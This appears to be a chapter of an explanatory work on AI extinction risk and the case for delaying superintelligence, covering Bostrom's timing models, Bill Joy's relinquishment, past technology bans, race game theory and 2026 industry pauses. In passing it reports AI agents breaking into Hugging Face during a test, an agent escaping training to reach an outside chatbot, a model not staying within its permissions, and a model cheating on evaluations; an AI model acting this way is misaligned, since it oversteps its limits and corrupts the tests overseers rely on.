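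People can expect human-level AI to arrive late without expecting benchmark scores to rise slowly. Forecasters in general overestimated AI's benchmark scores for 2025, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that this shouldn't change their views much. Some people expect a late date because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI, so any score, high or low, gives them little reason to move that date.

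The late arrival of superintelligence would reassure only people who also expect the final stage of progress to be slow or safety methods to improve by then. In other work, Thorstad questions whether the final stage would be fast, arguing that an intelligence explosion requires growth to continue even as good ideas become harder to find. Experience in industries such as agriculture and semiconductors supports him, but neither produced a machine that could take over the research, so their record may be a poor guide to AI.

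Physical experiments could also slow a takeoff. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) notes that Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days, while Yudkowsky wrote of weeks or less. In Luuk's simulations, a more intelligent agent is better at choosing which ideas to test, but each test takes just as long.

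Suppose one idea in ten is good. An agent recognises a good idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of choosing well is β + (1 − β) × 0.1. Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9, so the ordinary agent chooses well 19 per cent of the time and the superintelligent one 91 per cent. The superintelligence makes discoveries less than five times as fast as the ordinary agent. Its advantage increases when good ideas are rarer, but it can't exceed ninefold.

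That ceiling depends on the values Luuk chose for β, and an actual superintelligence might invent quicker tests or replace some of them with calculation. Luuk also accepts that the limit is much weaker for purely digital work, which includes most AI research. Slow experiments would therefore do more to delay new weapons or factories than to delay the intelligence explosion.

### Stated probabilities of extinction

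In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". An opinion article on Common Dreams quotes him as saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told CNN that the danger could rise sharply as soon as 2027 or 2028, when AI systems become able to do AI research themselves.

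Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, backed him up within hours. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said that nobody yet had a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at the company, added that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones.

These researchers know more than most people about what unreleased models can do. But they are a self-selected group, because people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to work on it, and Anthropic has long attracted people who worry about safety. Coxon's statement is much weaker than Hubinger's, since someone can believe AI could kill everyone and still think that very unlikely. Neither is limited to badly specified everyday goals.

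Surveys cover more people but have problems of their own. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked some of the researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others for the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. A disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster from any cause, so at least some of these answers depended on the wording. Both questions also combined extinction with disempowerment, so neither median is an estimate for extinction alone.

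Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rest on personal judgements about the steps of the argument, including how soon superintelligence will arrive. There is no record of past cases to check them against, as there is for house fires. Suppose two researchers both think that a superintelligence built with current methods would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone soon after it appeared. If one gives it a 50 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, her probability of extinction in that time is 10 per cent. If the other gives it a 10 per cent chance, his is 2 per cent. Their estimates for the decade differ fivefold because they disagree about when superintelligence will arrive, even though they agree about how dangerous it would be.

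## Bill Joy's call to give up technologies, and the cost of delay

People who agree on the probability of extinction can still disagree about whether to slow AI down, because delay also has drawbacks. Step 7 of the argument depends on those drawbacks. In his April 2000 Wired magazine essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that humanity should give up some technologies altogether.

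### What Joy feared

Joy began to worry in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him in a hotel bar that people would become robots or merge with them. He came to fear genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, which builds machines from individual atoms and molecules. Someone might engineer a plague, intelligent robots might replace people, or tiny machines might crowd out plants and bacteria until nothing else lived, a scenario known as "gray goo".

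All three can copy themselves. Joy wrote that a bomb explodes only once, but one robot can become many. If a machine and all its copies each made one copy every hour, there would be nearly 17 million of them after a day. Joy also thought that a small group could cause a disaster with these technologies, because it would need only knowledge, whereas makers of nuclear weapons needed rare materials and protected information.

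The robots in Joy's essay could cause deaths without being hostile. He quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robot industries in a completely free market to compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. As in the bottle factory, those deaths would be a side effect, but they would result from competition between many firms rather than from one machine with a badly specified goal.

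Joy considered two other ways to escape the danger and rejected both. Moving into space would leave most people behind. Defensive shields might be as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. For example, a swarm of protective nanomachines might attack living things, like an immune system that attacks its own body. That left relinquishment, his term for limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would have to check companies as well as government laboratories, and scientists would need a strong ethical code and the courage to report violations.

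Joy uses the atomic bomb as an example of what happens without such limits. Physicists began work on it because they feared Hitler would get one first, but they continued after Germany surrendered. Joy thinks the most likely reason was momentum. In 1946 the United Nations received the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, but governments never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

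Some of Joy's forecasts were premature. In 2000, he thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody has built one. A ban on nanotechnology then would have given up real benefits to prevent a danger that didn't appear when he expected. The danger could still be real, but restraint based on forecasts risks this kind of loss.

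### Kurzweil's narrower restraint

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared Joy's fears and often defended them against sceptics, but he rejected Joy's call to give up the technologies. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and he asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that the work on their cures was over. He also doubted that giving up whole fields was possible. Nanotechnology, for instance, comes from a trend towards smaller parts that runs through all of engineering, so no one could stop it by cancelling a single project. If responsible researchers abandoned whole fields, he argued, development would continue underground, and terrorists might end up with all the expertise.

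Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, argued in Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* that a ban that is 99.99 per cent effective leaves the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignore it. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and argued that enforcing it would create a dystopia.

Merkle's objection is strong against a permanent ban on something that one person can make in secret. It is weaker against a delay, because a ban that drives away most of the money and talent still slows the work. It also applies less well to today's AI than to Joy's plagues, because training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. Training may become easier to hide, however. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a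 training run that needs 10,000 chips now will need about 120 in four years.

Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained relinquishment", giving up specific dangerous designs while keeping the rest of the field. One guideline would forbid machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another would let machines replicate only if they fetched the instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them. In *Responses to Joy in Wired*, he accepted that such rules wouldn't solve the problem by themselves, but said they would give people more time to develop defences.

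He cited the computer virus, a self-replicating program that hadn't existed a few decades earlier, as evidence that defences can work. He estimated that the damage from viruses was much less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers and networks, and he expected an even stronger response to anything deadly. But people learned to stop viruses from experience with thousands of them, and a threat that could kill everyone might leave no survivors to learn from it.

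### Asilomar, biological weapons and cloning

Joy and Kurzweil were arguing partly about whether people can hold a technology back at all. There are several cases to learn from.

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that might infect people. The moratorium held until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. Compliance was good, although in 1977 a laboratory in San Francisco used a piece of bacterial DNA that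 officials hadn't yet certified.

The delay did little harm. Scientists produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, three years after Asilomar. But the field was small and relied on public money that officials could withhold, and few companies yet had much at stake. AI developers, by contrast, compete for enormous revenues and get much of their money from private investors. Asilomar is a better precedent for a short pause that ends in safety rules than for giving up a technology.

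Joy's "shining example" of giving up a technology was biological weapons, which the United States renounced in 1969 without waiting for anyone else, partly because others could easily copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned their development, production and stockpiling since 1975. The Soviet Union helped to draft the treaty and then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified the treaty, also made biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. The convention has no inspectorate, and talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001.

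The treaty still has value, since most countries have no biological weapons and none openly defends having them. But it bans the weapons and not biological research, so it is closer to Kurzweil's restraint than to Joy's. Generals also doubted that germs were much use in battle, whereas a government that expects AI to strengthen its economy and army would give up more by stopping and have more reason to cheat.

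The bans on cloning babies are the most successful of these cases. Dozens of countries adopted them after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and nearly 30 years later no one has verified a case of a cloned child. The company Clonaid claimed one in 2002 but never produced evidence. Scientists continued to clone human embryos for research, which many of these laws allow. In a related field, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls, and a court sent him to prison.

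Cloning was easy to give up because it offers no military advantage and little profit, most infertile couples have other options, and cloned animals often die young. A single violation would also harm few people, whereas one superintelligence with the wrong goal might be enough to cause disaster.

These cases show that people can sometimes hold a technology back. But in each case they gave up something narrow that most of them didn't badly want. None required them to abandon a profitable, general-purpose technology, as a long halt to advanced AI would.

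### Which technology should come first

If a dangerous technology will arrive anyway, the order in which technologies arrive may matter more than the date. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, in the same paper as the paperclip example. He assumed that if superintelligence is feasible, someone will probably build it eventually. A successful superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as weapons made with nanotechnology.

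Suppose nanotechnology and superintelligence each have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a superintelligence that goes well removes the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 10 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. Bostrom concluded that people should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

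The two halves of that advice can conflict. If hurrying raises the risk from superintelligence from 10 to 20 per cent, it is slightly better to take the time to be careful and let nanotechnology come first. The argument also depends on Joy being wrong about what restraint can achieve, because if people could permanently refrain from building either technology, they would avoid both risks.

A year earlier, Bostrom had named the more general idea differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For example, vaccines should come before engineered germs. For AI, it would mean funding containment, monitoring and ways to check a system's goals while holding back increases in capability. Vermeer's proposals for pandemic surveillance and safety research, made after the RAND study, follow the same logic.

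Joy's objection to shields also applies here, because protective research can have dangerous uses. Training with human feedback made language models more likely to do what people ask, but it also turned them into products that millions of people wanted, which brought in money for more capable models. Differential development still has an advantage over relinquishment because it can help even if only some countries or companies take part. A new method for detecting misaligned behaviour is useful to everyone, including those who refuse to slow down.

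### What one year costs people now alive

If a superintelligence would cure disease and ageing, delaying it would let people die whom it could have saved. Suppose that launching one today would kill everyone with probability *p*, and would otherwise prevent all deaths from other causes. Suppose also that a fraction *m* of people die each year.

Without a delay, a share 1 − *p* of the people now alive would benefit. During a delay of *d* years, about *m* × *d* of them die. If the delay cuts the extinction risk by *c*, the share who benefit is about (1 − *m* × *d*) × (1 − *p* + *c*). For short delays, this is better than launching at once if:

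*c* > *m* × *d* × (1 − *p*)

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, so *m* is about 0.0073. If *p* is 0.1, a one-year delay has to cut the risk by 0.0073 × 0.9 = 0.0066, or about 0.66 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 10 per cent to below about 9.3 per cent.

There is also a limit to how long people now alive should wait. At a steady death rate of 0.73 per cent a year, a tenth of them will have died after about 14 years. A longer delay would do them more harm than good, even if it completely removed a 10 per cent risk. If the risk were only 1 per cent, the limit would be about 17 months.

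### Bostrom's model of the best launch date

Bostrom (2026) does a more elaborate version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine improves enormously.

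His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years. Launching then increases average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the risk of extinction. In this model, any risk below about 97 per cent would be acceptable.

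That startling figure depends on the alternative being a permanent ban. It doesn't imply that people should accept a 90 per cent risk today if they could wait for a lower one. Bostrom therefore also works out how long to wait when safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is:

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁))

Here *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, and *r* is the rate at which the risk declines. The death rate is *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one. He sets *m*₀ at 1/40, or 0.025, and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. If the starting risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best delay is about eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results for other cases:

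| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
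| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is longest when research lowers the risk fairly slowly. If research is fast, the risk is soon low enough to launch, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves too little. People who care less about the distant future should usually wait longer, because the extra centuries of life count for less to them. If they value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the best delay for a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year rises from zero to 29 years.

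Bostrom's annual death rate of 0.025 overstates the harm that delay does at first. It gives the right average lifespan, but it assumes that people are equally likely to die at any age. Much of the world's population is young, and the share who die in a year is less than a third of that rate. In the eight-month example, a year of research cuts the risk by 2 percentage points. By the simple rule above, the harm from a year's delay is 0.025 × 0.8, also 2 points, at Bostrom's rate, but less than 0.6 points at the actual rate.

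If *m*₀ is 0.0073, his formula gives a best delay of nearly 12 years for this case. That is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. If the rate averages 1 per cent, the best delay is between eight and nine years, still much longer than eight months.

### A pause just before launch

Another version of the model gives results that depend less on the death rate. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system ready to launch, because they can then study the system and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years, and 2 per cent after that.

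A starting risk of 20 per cent would fall to about 14 per cent in those first few months and to about 10.5 per cent after 1.3 years, the best time to launch in the model. Waiting another year would lower the risk by only about half a percentage point, while the loss from waiting would be about 0.65 points even at the actual death rate.

Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. In some of his scenarios, it is best to speed up even the early stage, to reach the productive period of safety research sooner. He also recommends basing the launch date on test results, so that a system that keeps failing its tests waits longer than one that passes.

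The advice assumes that a finished system stays under control while people study it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. If a more capable system could escape in the same way, the danger would begin before launch, and the months that are most useful for safety in the model could be the most dangerous. The advice also assumes that developers would stop once they had a working system, even with a rival close behind.

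### The old, the young and the promised cures

An average for everyone alive hides large differences between people. If the extinction risk is 10 per cent, a healthy 20-year-old, who has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying this year, gains from a year's delay if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying this year gains only if it cuts the risk by more than about 9 points. Bostrom accepts that old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch, and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours speed. Anyone who thinks 70 years is a full life and more years add little should prefer a longer delay. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that people mostly find extra years unattractive because of the illness and loneliness that now come with them.

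The comparison with surgery is flawed because a patient chooses to risk his own life, while the people who launch a superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of 20-year-olds who would rather wait. They might also have personal reasons to hurry. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. He warned that sharing safety techniques with them might not always reduce the danger, presumably because they would launch as soon as the risk was low enough for them.

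The case for speed is weaker if superintelligence might not provide the cures. If there is only a one in four chance that it would, and every death counts equally, the expected loss of life from a year's delay is a quarter of what it would be if the cures were certain. To be justified, the delay would then have to reduce the risk by about 0.16 percentage points, instead of 0.66.

The comparison between launching now and never launching is less sensitive to doubt, as long as very long lives remain possible. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, Bostrom's highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 33 per cent. But if there were a 10 per cent chance that people would live another 1,400 years and a 90 per cent chance that they would get only the usual 40, the average would be 176 years, and a risk of up to 77 per cent would still be acceptable. Even a 1 per cent chance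 of such long lives would justify a risk of about 25 per cent. These results depend heavily on a small chance of an enormous benefit, and many people would not want to bet their lives that way. Bostrom notes that few would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He allows for this by giving later years of life less weight, which lengthens the best delays without changing the overall pattern.

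Delay also does less harm if cures can come from sources other than AGI. Bostrom says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 per cent within five years without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is still decades away. AI systems built only for medical research might provide part of the benefit during a pause, so a rule that restricted general-purpose systems but exempted medical ones would lead to fewer deaths from delay than a halt to all AI.

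### If future generations count

The answer changes if possible future people matter as much as those alive today. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that the group of galaxies around our own has about 10 trillion stars, each of which might support 10 billion people. On those figures, every second of delay in settling them loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few years loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

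By this standard, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.66 points if only people now alive count. In practice the threshold would be higher, because humanity faces other dangers while it waits. If something else had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year, and a successful superintelligence would end that danger, the same rule would apply with 0.001 in place of *m*. A year's delay would then have to cut a 10 per cent risk by about 0.09 points, which is still only about a seventh of the 0.66 points.

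Philosophers disagree about whether it is bad if happy people never come to exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so the trillions of lives that never begin do not count. Bostrom recognised in 2003 that people who hold this view should weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger that people now alive will die of old age first. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts the view throughout and leaves the effect on future generations for later work. In an online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that the view is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. The paper's short delays are therefore not his overall recommendation for humanity.

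### Delays that increase the risk

All these calculations assume that people can simply choose to delay AI and that delay makes it safer. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could backfire. It could come too early, achieve nothing visible and make people less willing to pause when it matters. It could exempt national security and so move the work into military programmes with less public oversight, or it could become permanent by default.

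A pause could also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Suppose it stops the training of larger models for five years, but the world's stock of AI chips keeps doubling annually. Developers would then have 32 times as many chips, and could make years' worth of progress in months. Safety researchers would have had five more years to work, but only on much weaker systems than the ones that followed.

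Bostrom thinks it is less risky for a leading company to use its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But with leads of only a few months, such a pause can't last long. A longer one requires agreement between companies or governments. It also has to include enough safety research to justify the delay, since 60 million people will die in each year of a pause whether or not anyone uses the time well.

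## The 2023 pause letter and the 2026 calls to slow down

The best-known attempt to bring about such an agreement is the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published it in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key actor. If the laboratories couldn't arrange that quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Work on existing models could continue, but they wanted more of it to go into making those models accurate, transparent and safe.

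Under the 2023 letter's proposal, laboratories and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would audit compliance. The rules would have to ensure that any system following them was safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help governments set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research.

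Human extinction was only one of the worries behind the letter, which also mentions propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories about their motives. According to Wired's account of the interviews, relatively few saw AI as a looming threat to humanity, and many doubted that the pause would happen.

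No major laboratory announced a pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't start for some time. OpenAI could therefore have met the letter's main demand for a while without changing its plans.

Governments acted on some of the proposals in the longer list. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and set up an institute to test models. In the United States, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

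### Objections to a six-month pause

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed the pause because he thought it would benefit China. How much a rival gains depends on how far behind it is. A company with a 12-month lead keeps half of it after pausing alone for six months, while a company with a two-month lead ends up four months behind. The signatories asked for a pause that included all key actors, which would avoid this problem. But they offered no way to bring in Chinese laboratories, and few people expected governments to arrange that within weeks.

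Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire, partly because stored-up computing power would make progress jump when the pause ended. Six months is too short for a large jump, because even with the number of chips doubling every year, developers would have only about 41 per cent more at the end. The extra chips would also mostly bring progress back to where it would have been without the pause. The harm is that a rapid catch-up leaves researchers less time with each intermediate model. Governments could reduce this harm by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps.

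Yudkowsky declined to sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. Nobody expected to work out how to control a superintelligence by the autumn of 2023, and the signatories didn't claim otherwise. Six months might have been enough to agree on the tests and auditors that a later, longer pause would need. This preparation is a reasonable defence of the letter, but it doesn't show that the pause itself would have made extinction much less likely.

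Some critics thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do. Its first footnote cites a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, who promptly rejected the letter. They said that talk of powerful digital minds fed the industry's hype and drew attention away from harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. The signatories could reply that audits, liability and labels for synthetic content would help with present harms too. It was also easier to accuse the letter of hype in 2023, before AI agents had broken into Hugging Face on their own initiative.

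### Why two laboratories race

The letter describes an "out-of-control race", and a race can continue even if everyone in it would rather stop. Suppose two laboratories compete for a market worth 100. If both pause or both race, each gets 50. If only one pauses, it gets 10 and its rival gets 90. Suppose also that a catastrophe would leave both with nothing, and that its probability is 10 per cent if both pause, 30 per cent if one races and 50 per cent if both do. On average, a laboratory gets more by racing whether its rival pauses (63 rather than 45) or races (25 rather than 7), so both race and get 25 each, although both would get 45 if they paused.

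A laboratory that races alone can therefore expect 90 × 0.7 = 63. The other expected payoffs work the same way:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 7, B gets 63 |
| **A races** | A gets 63, B gets 7 | A gets 25, B gets 25 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 63 instead of 45 if B pauses, and 25 instead of 7 if B races. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 25, although both would get 45 from a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the name to today's AI companies.

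Inspection can make keeping the promise the better choice. Suppose both laboratories promise to pause, and an inspector has a probability *q* of catching a cheat early enough for the other laboratory to resume work and catch up. A cheat then gets 25 if caught and 63 if not, or 63 − 38*q* on average. This is less than the 45 from keeping the promise when *q* is above about 47 per cent. If a caught cheat is also fined 50, a 21 per cent chance of detection is enough. But if the inspector only publishes a report, and there is no fine or response from the rival, the cheat still gets 63.

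The result also depends on how dangerous the laboratories think racing is. If a laboratory believes that a single racer brings a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe, its expected payoff from racing while its rival pauses is only 90 × 0.4 = 36, so it would rather pause as long as its rival does. It may still race if it expects its rival to race. Such a laboratory needs reassurance that its rival is pausing more than it needs the threat of punishment, and inspection can provide that reassurance too.

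In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a pause that starts when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Its developer would stop certain work and notify other developers, who would also stop. They would resume once they understood the danger and had put safeguards in place. This answers the complaint that six months is an arbitrary length, but only if the tests work. METR had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's ability because the model cheated so often, which shows how a model might make the tests unreliable.

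Inspectors would also find very large training runs easier to check than other work. From outside the company, further training of an existing model may look much like ordinary use, and a researcher testing a better algorithm may leave no visible sign.

### From a pledge to a request for tools

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development of more capable models if its safeguards weren't adequate, even if it had to pause alone. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

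The payoff table predicts this choice, since the laboratory that pauses alone gets 7. The new condition may also rarely apply, because the AI Futures Project found that the leading American companies were at most about two months apart, which is hardly a significant lead. The pledge had value only in situations where keeping it would hurt, and Anthropic removed it for those situations. This criticism holds even if, as Anthropic's defenders can say, a pause by one careful company would put less careful ones in front.

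In June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. More than 1,200 people had signed within days.

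The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one laboratory from slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) quotes their statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

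They therefore asked for much less than the signatories of 2023, but they were the people who would have to pause. A request for tools is easier to sign than a request to stop, because it requires nothing of the signatory's own employer. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Leo Gao, who works there, went further. He compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required a coordinated slowdown.

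### What the companies stopped

Some work did stop in 2026, mainly after the intrusion into Hugging Face. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had to pause training because of it. The details come mostly from news agencies and the companies' own posts, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

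| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Until it is confident in additional safeguards |
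| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date announced |

The August pauses were shorter than the six months proposed in the 2023 letter, and they covered particular kinds of work rather than all training of more powerful systems. OpenAI's September pause was broader and followed the escape on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. Reuters reported that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

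Shelving a release is the easiest of these measures for outsiders to confirm, because customers can see that the product isn't there. But it is a poor indicator of safety, because an unreleased model can still do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had never released. For the training pauses, outsiders had to rely on the companies' word. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days to investigate the intrusion, but that wasn't a way to check that training had stopped.

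The US government had meanwhile shown that it could restrict access to AI models. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These measures limited who could use finished models but didn't stop anyone from training new ones.

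### Amodei's three steps

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole field should slow down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, adding that progress would still seem fast. He had long believed that building AI too fast was reckless, but that not building it would mean giving up cures and leaving the technology to authoritarian governments. He now thought that investing in safety would not be enough unless capabilities also advanced more slowly.

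His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone far beyond their task. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months, more powerful misaligned agents might take over large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a disaster, but it would be very far from human extinction.

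Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. They check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it could be legally difficult.
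3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The legal difficulty in the second step is presumably competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. An agreement to slow down could look like an agreement to keep products off the market.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* says that Anthropic would take only the first step by itself. Altman promised that OpenAI would take it too. This step alone would not slow progress, but it would add the inspector missing from the payoff table. Evaluators inside the company could check whether a training run had really stopped, and might notice kinds of work that can't be seen from outside.

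Musk supported the essay, but he thought research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from public use. His version of "pacing" would make the products on sale safer without slowing the race inside the laboratories.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. By the simple rule for people now alive, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers a 10 per cent risk of extinction by at least about 1.3 percentage points. If he is right, such a delay easily meets that standard. His evidence is his judgement that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", which is plausible but hard to quantify.

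In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. If the leading company wrote the terms of a slowdown, they could protect its lead, whatever its motives. This is a reason for somebody else to set the terms, but it isn't an argument against slowing down.

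Amodei moved towards that position in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation alongside the steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily. Amodei argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and rejects the idea that it is fixed.

### Too much restraint or too little

The Trump administration rejects a general slowdown. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes the president as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's word for AI in general. He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said its bad elements need watching. Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In an interview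 that May, he questioned whether China would stop if the United States did.
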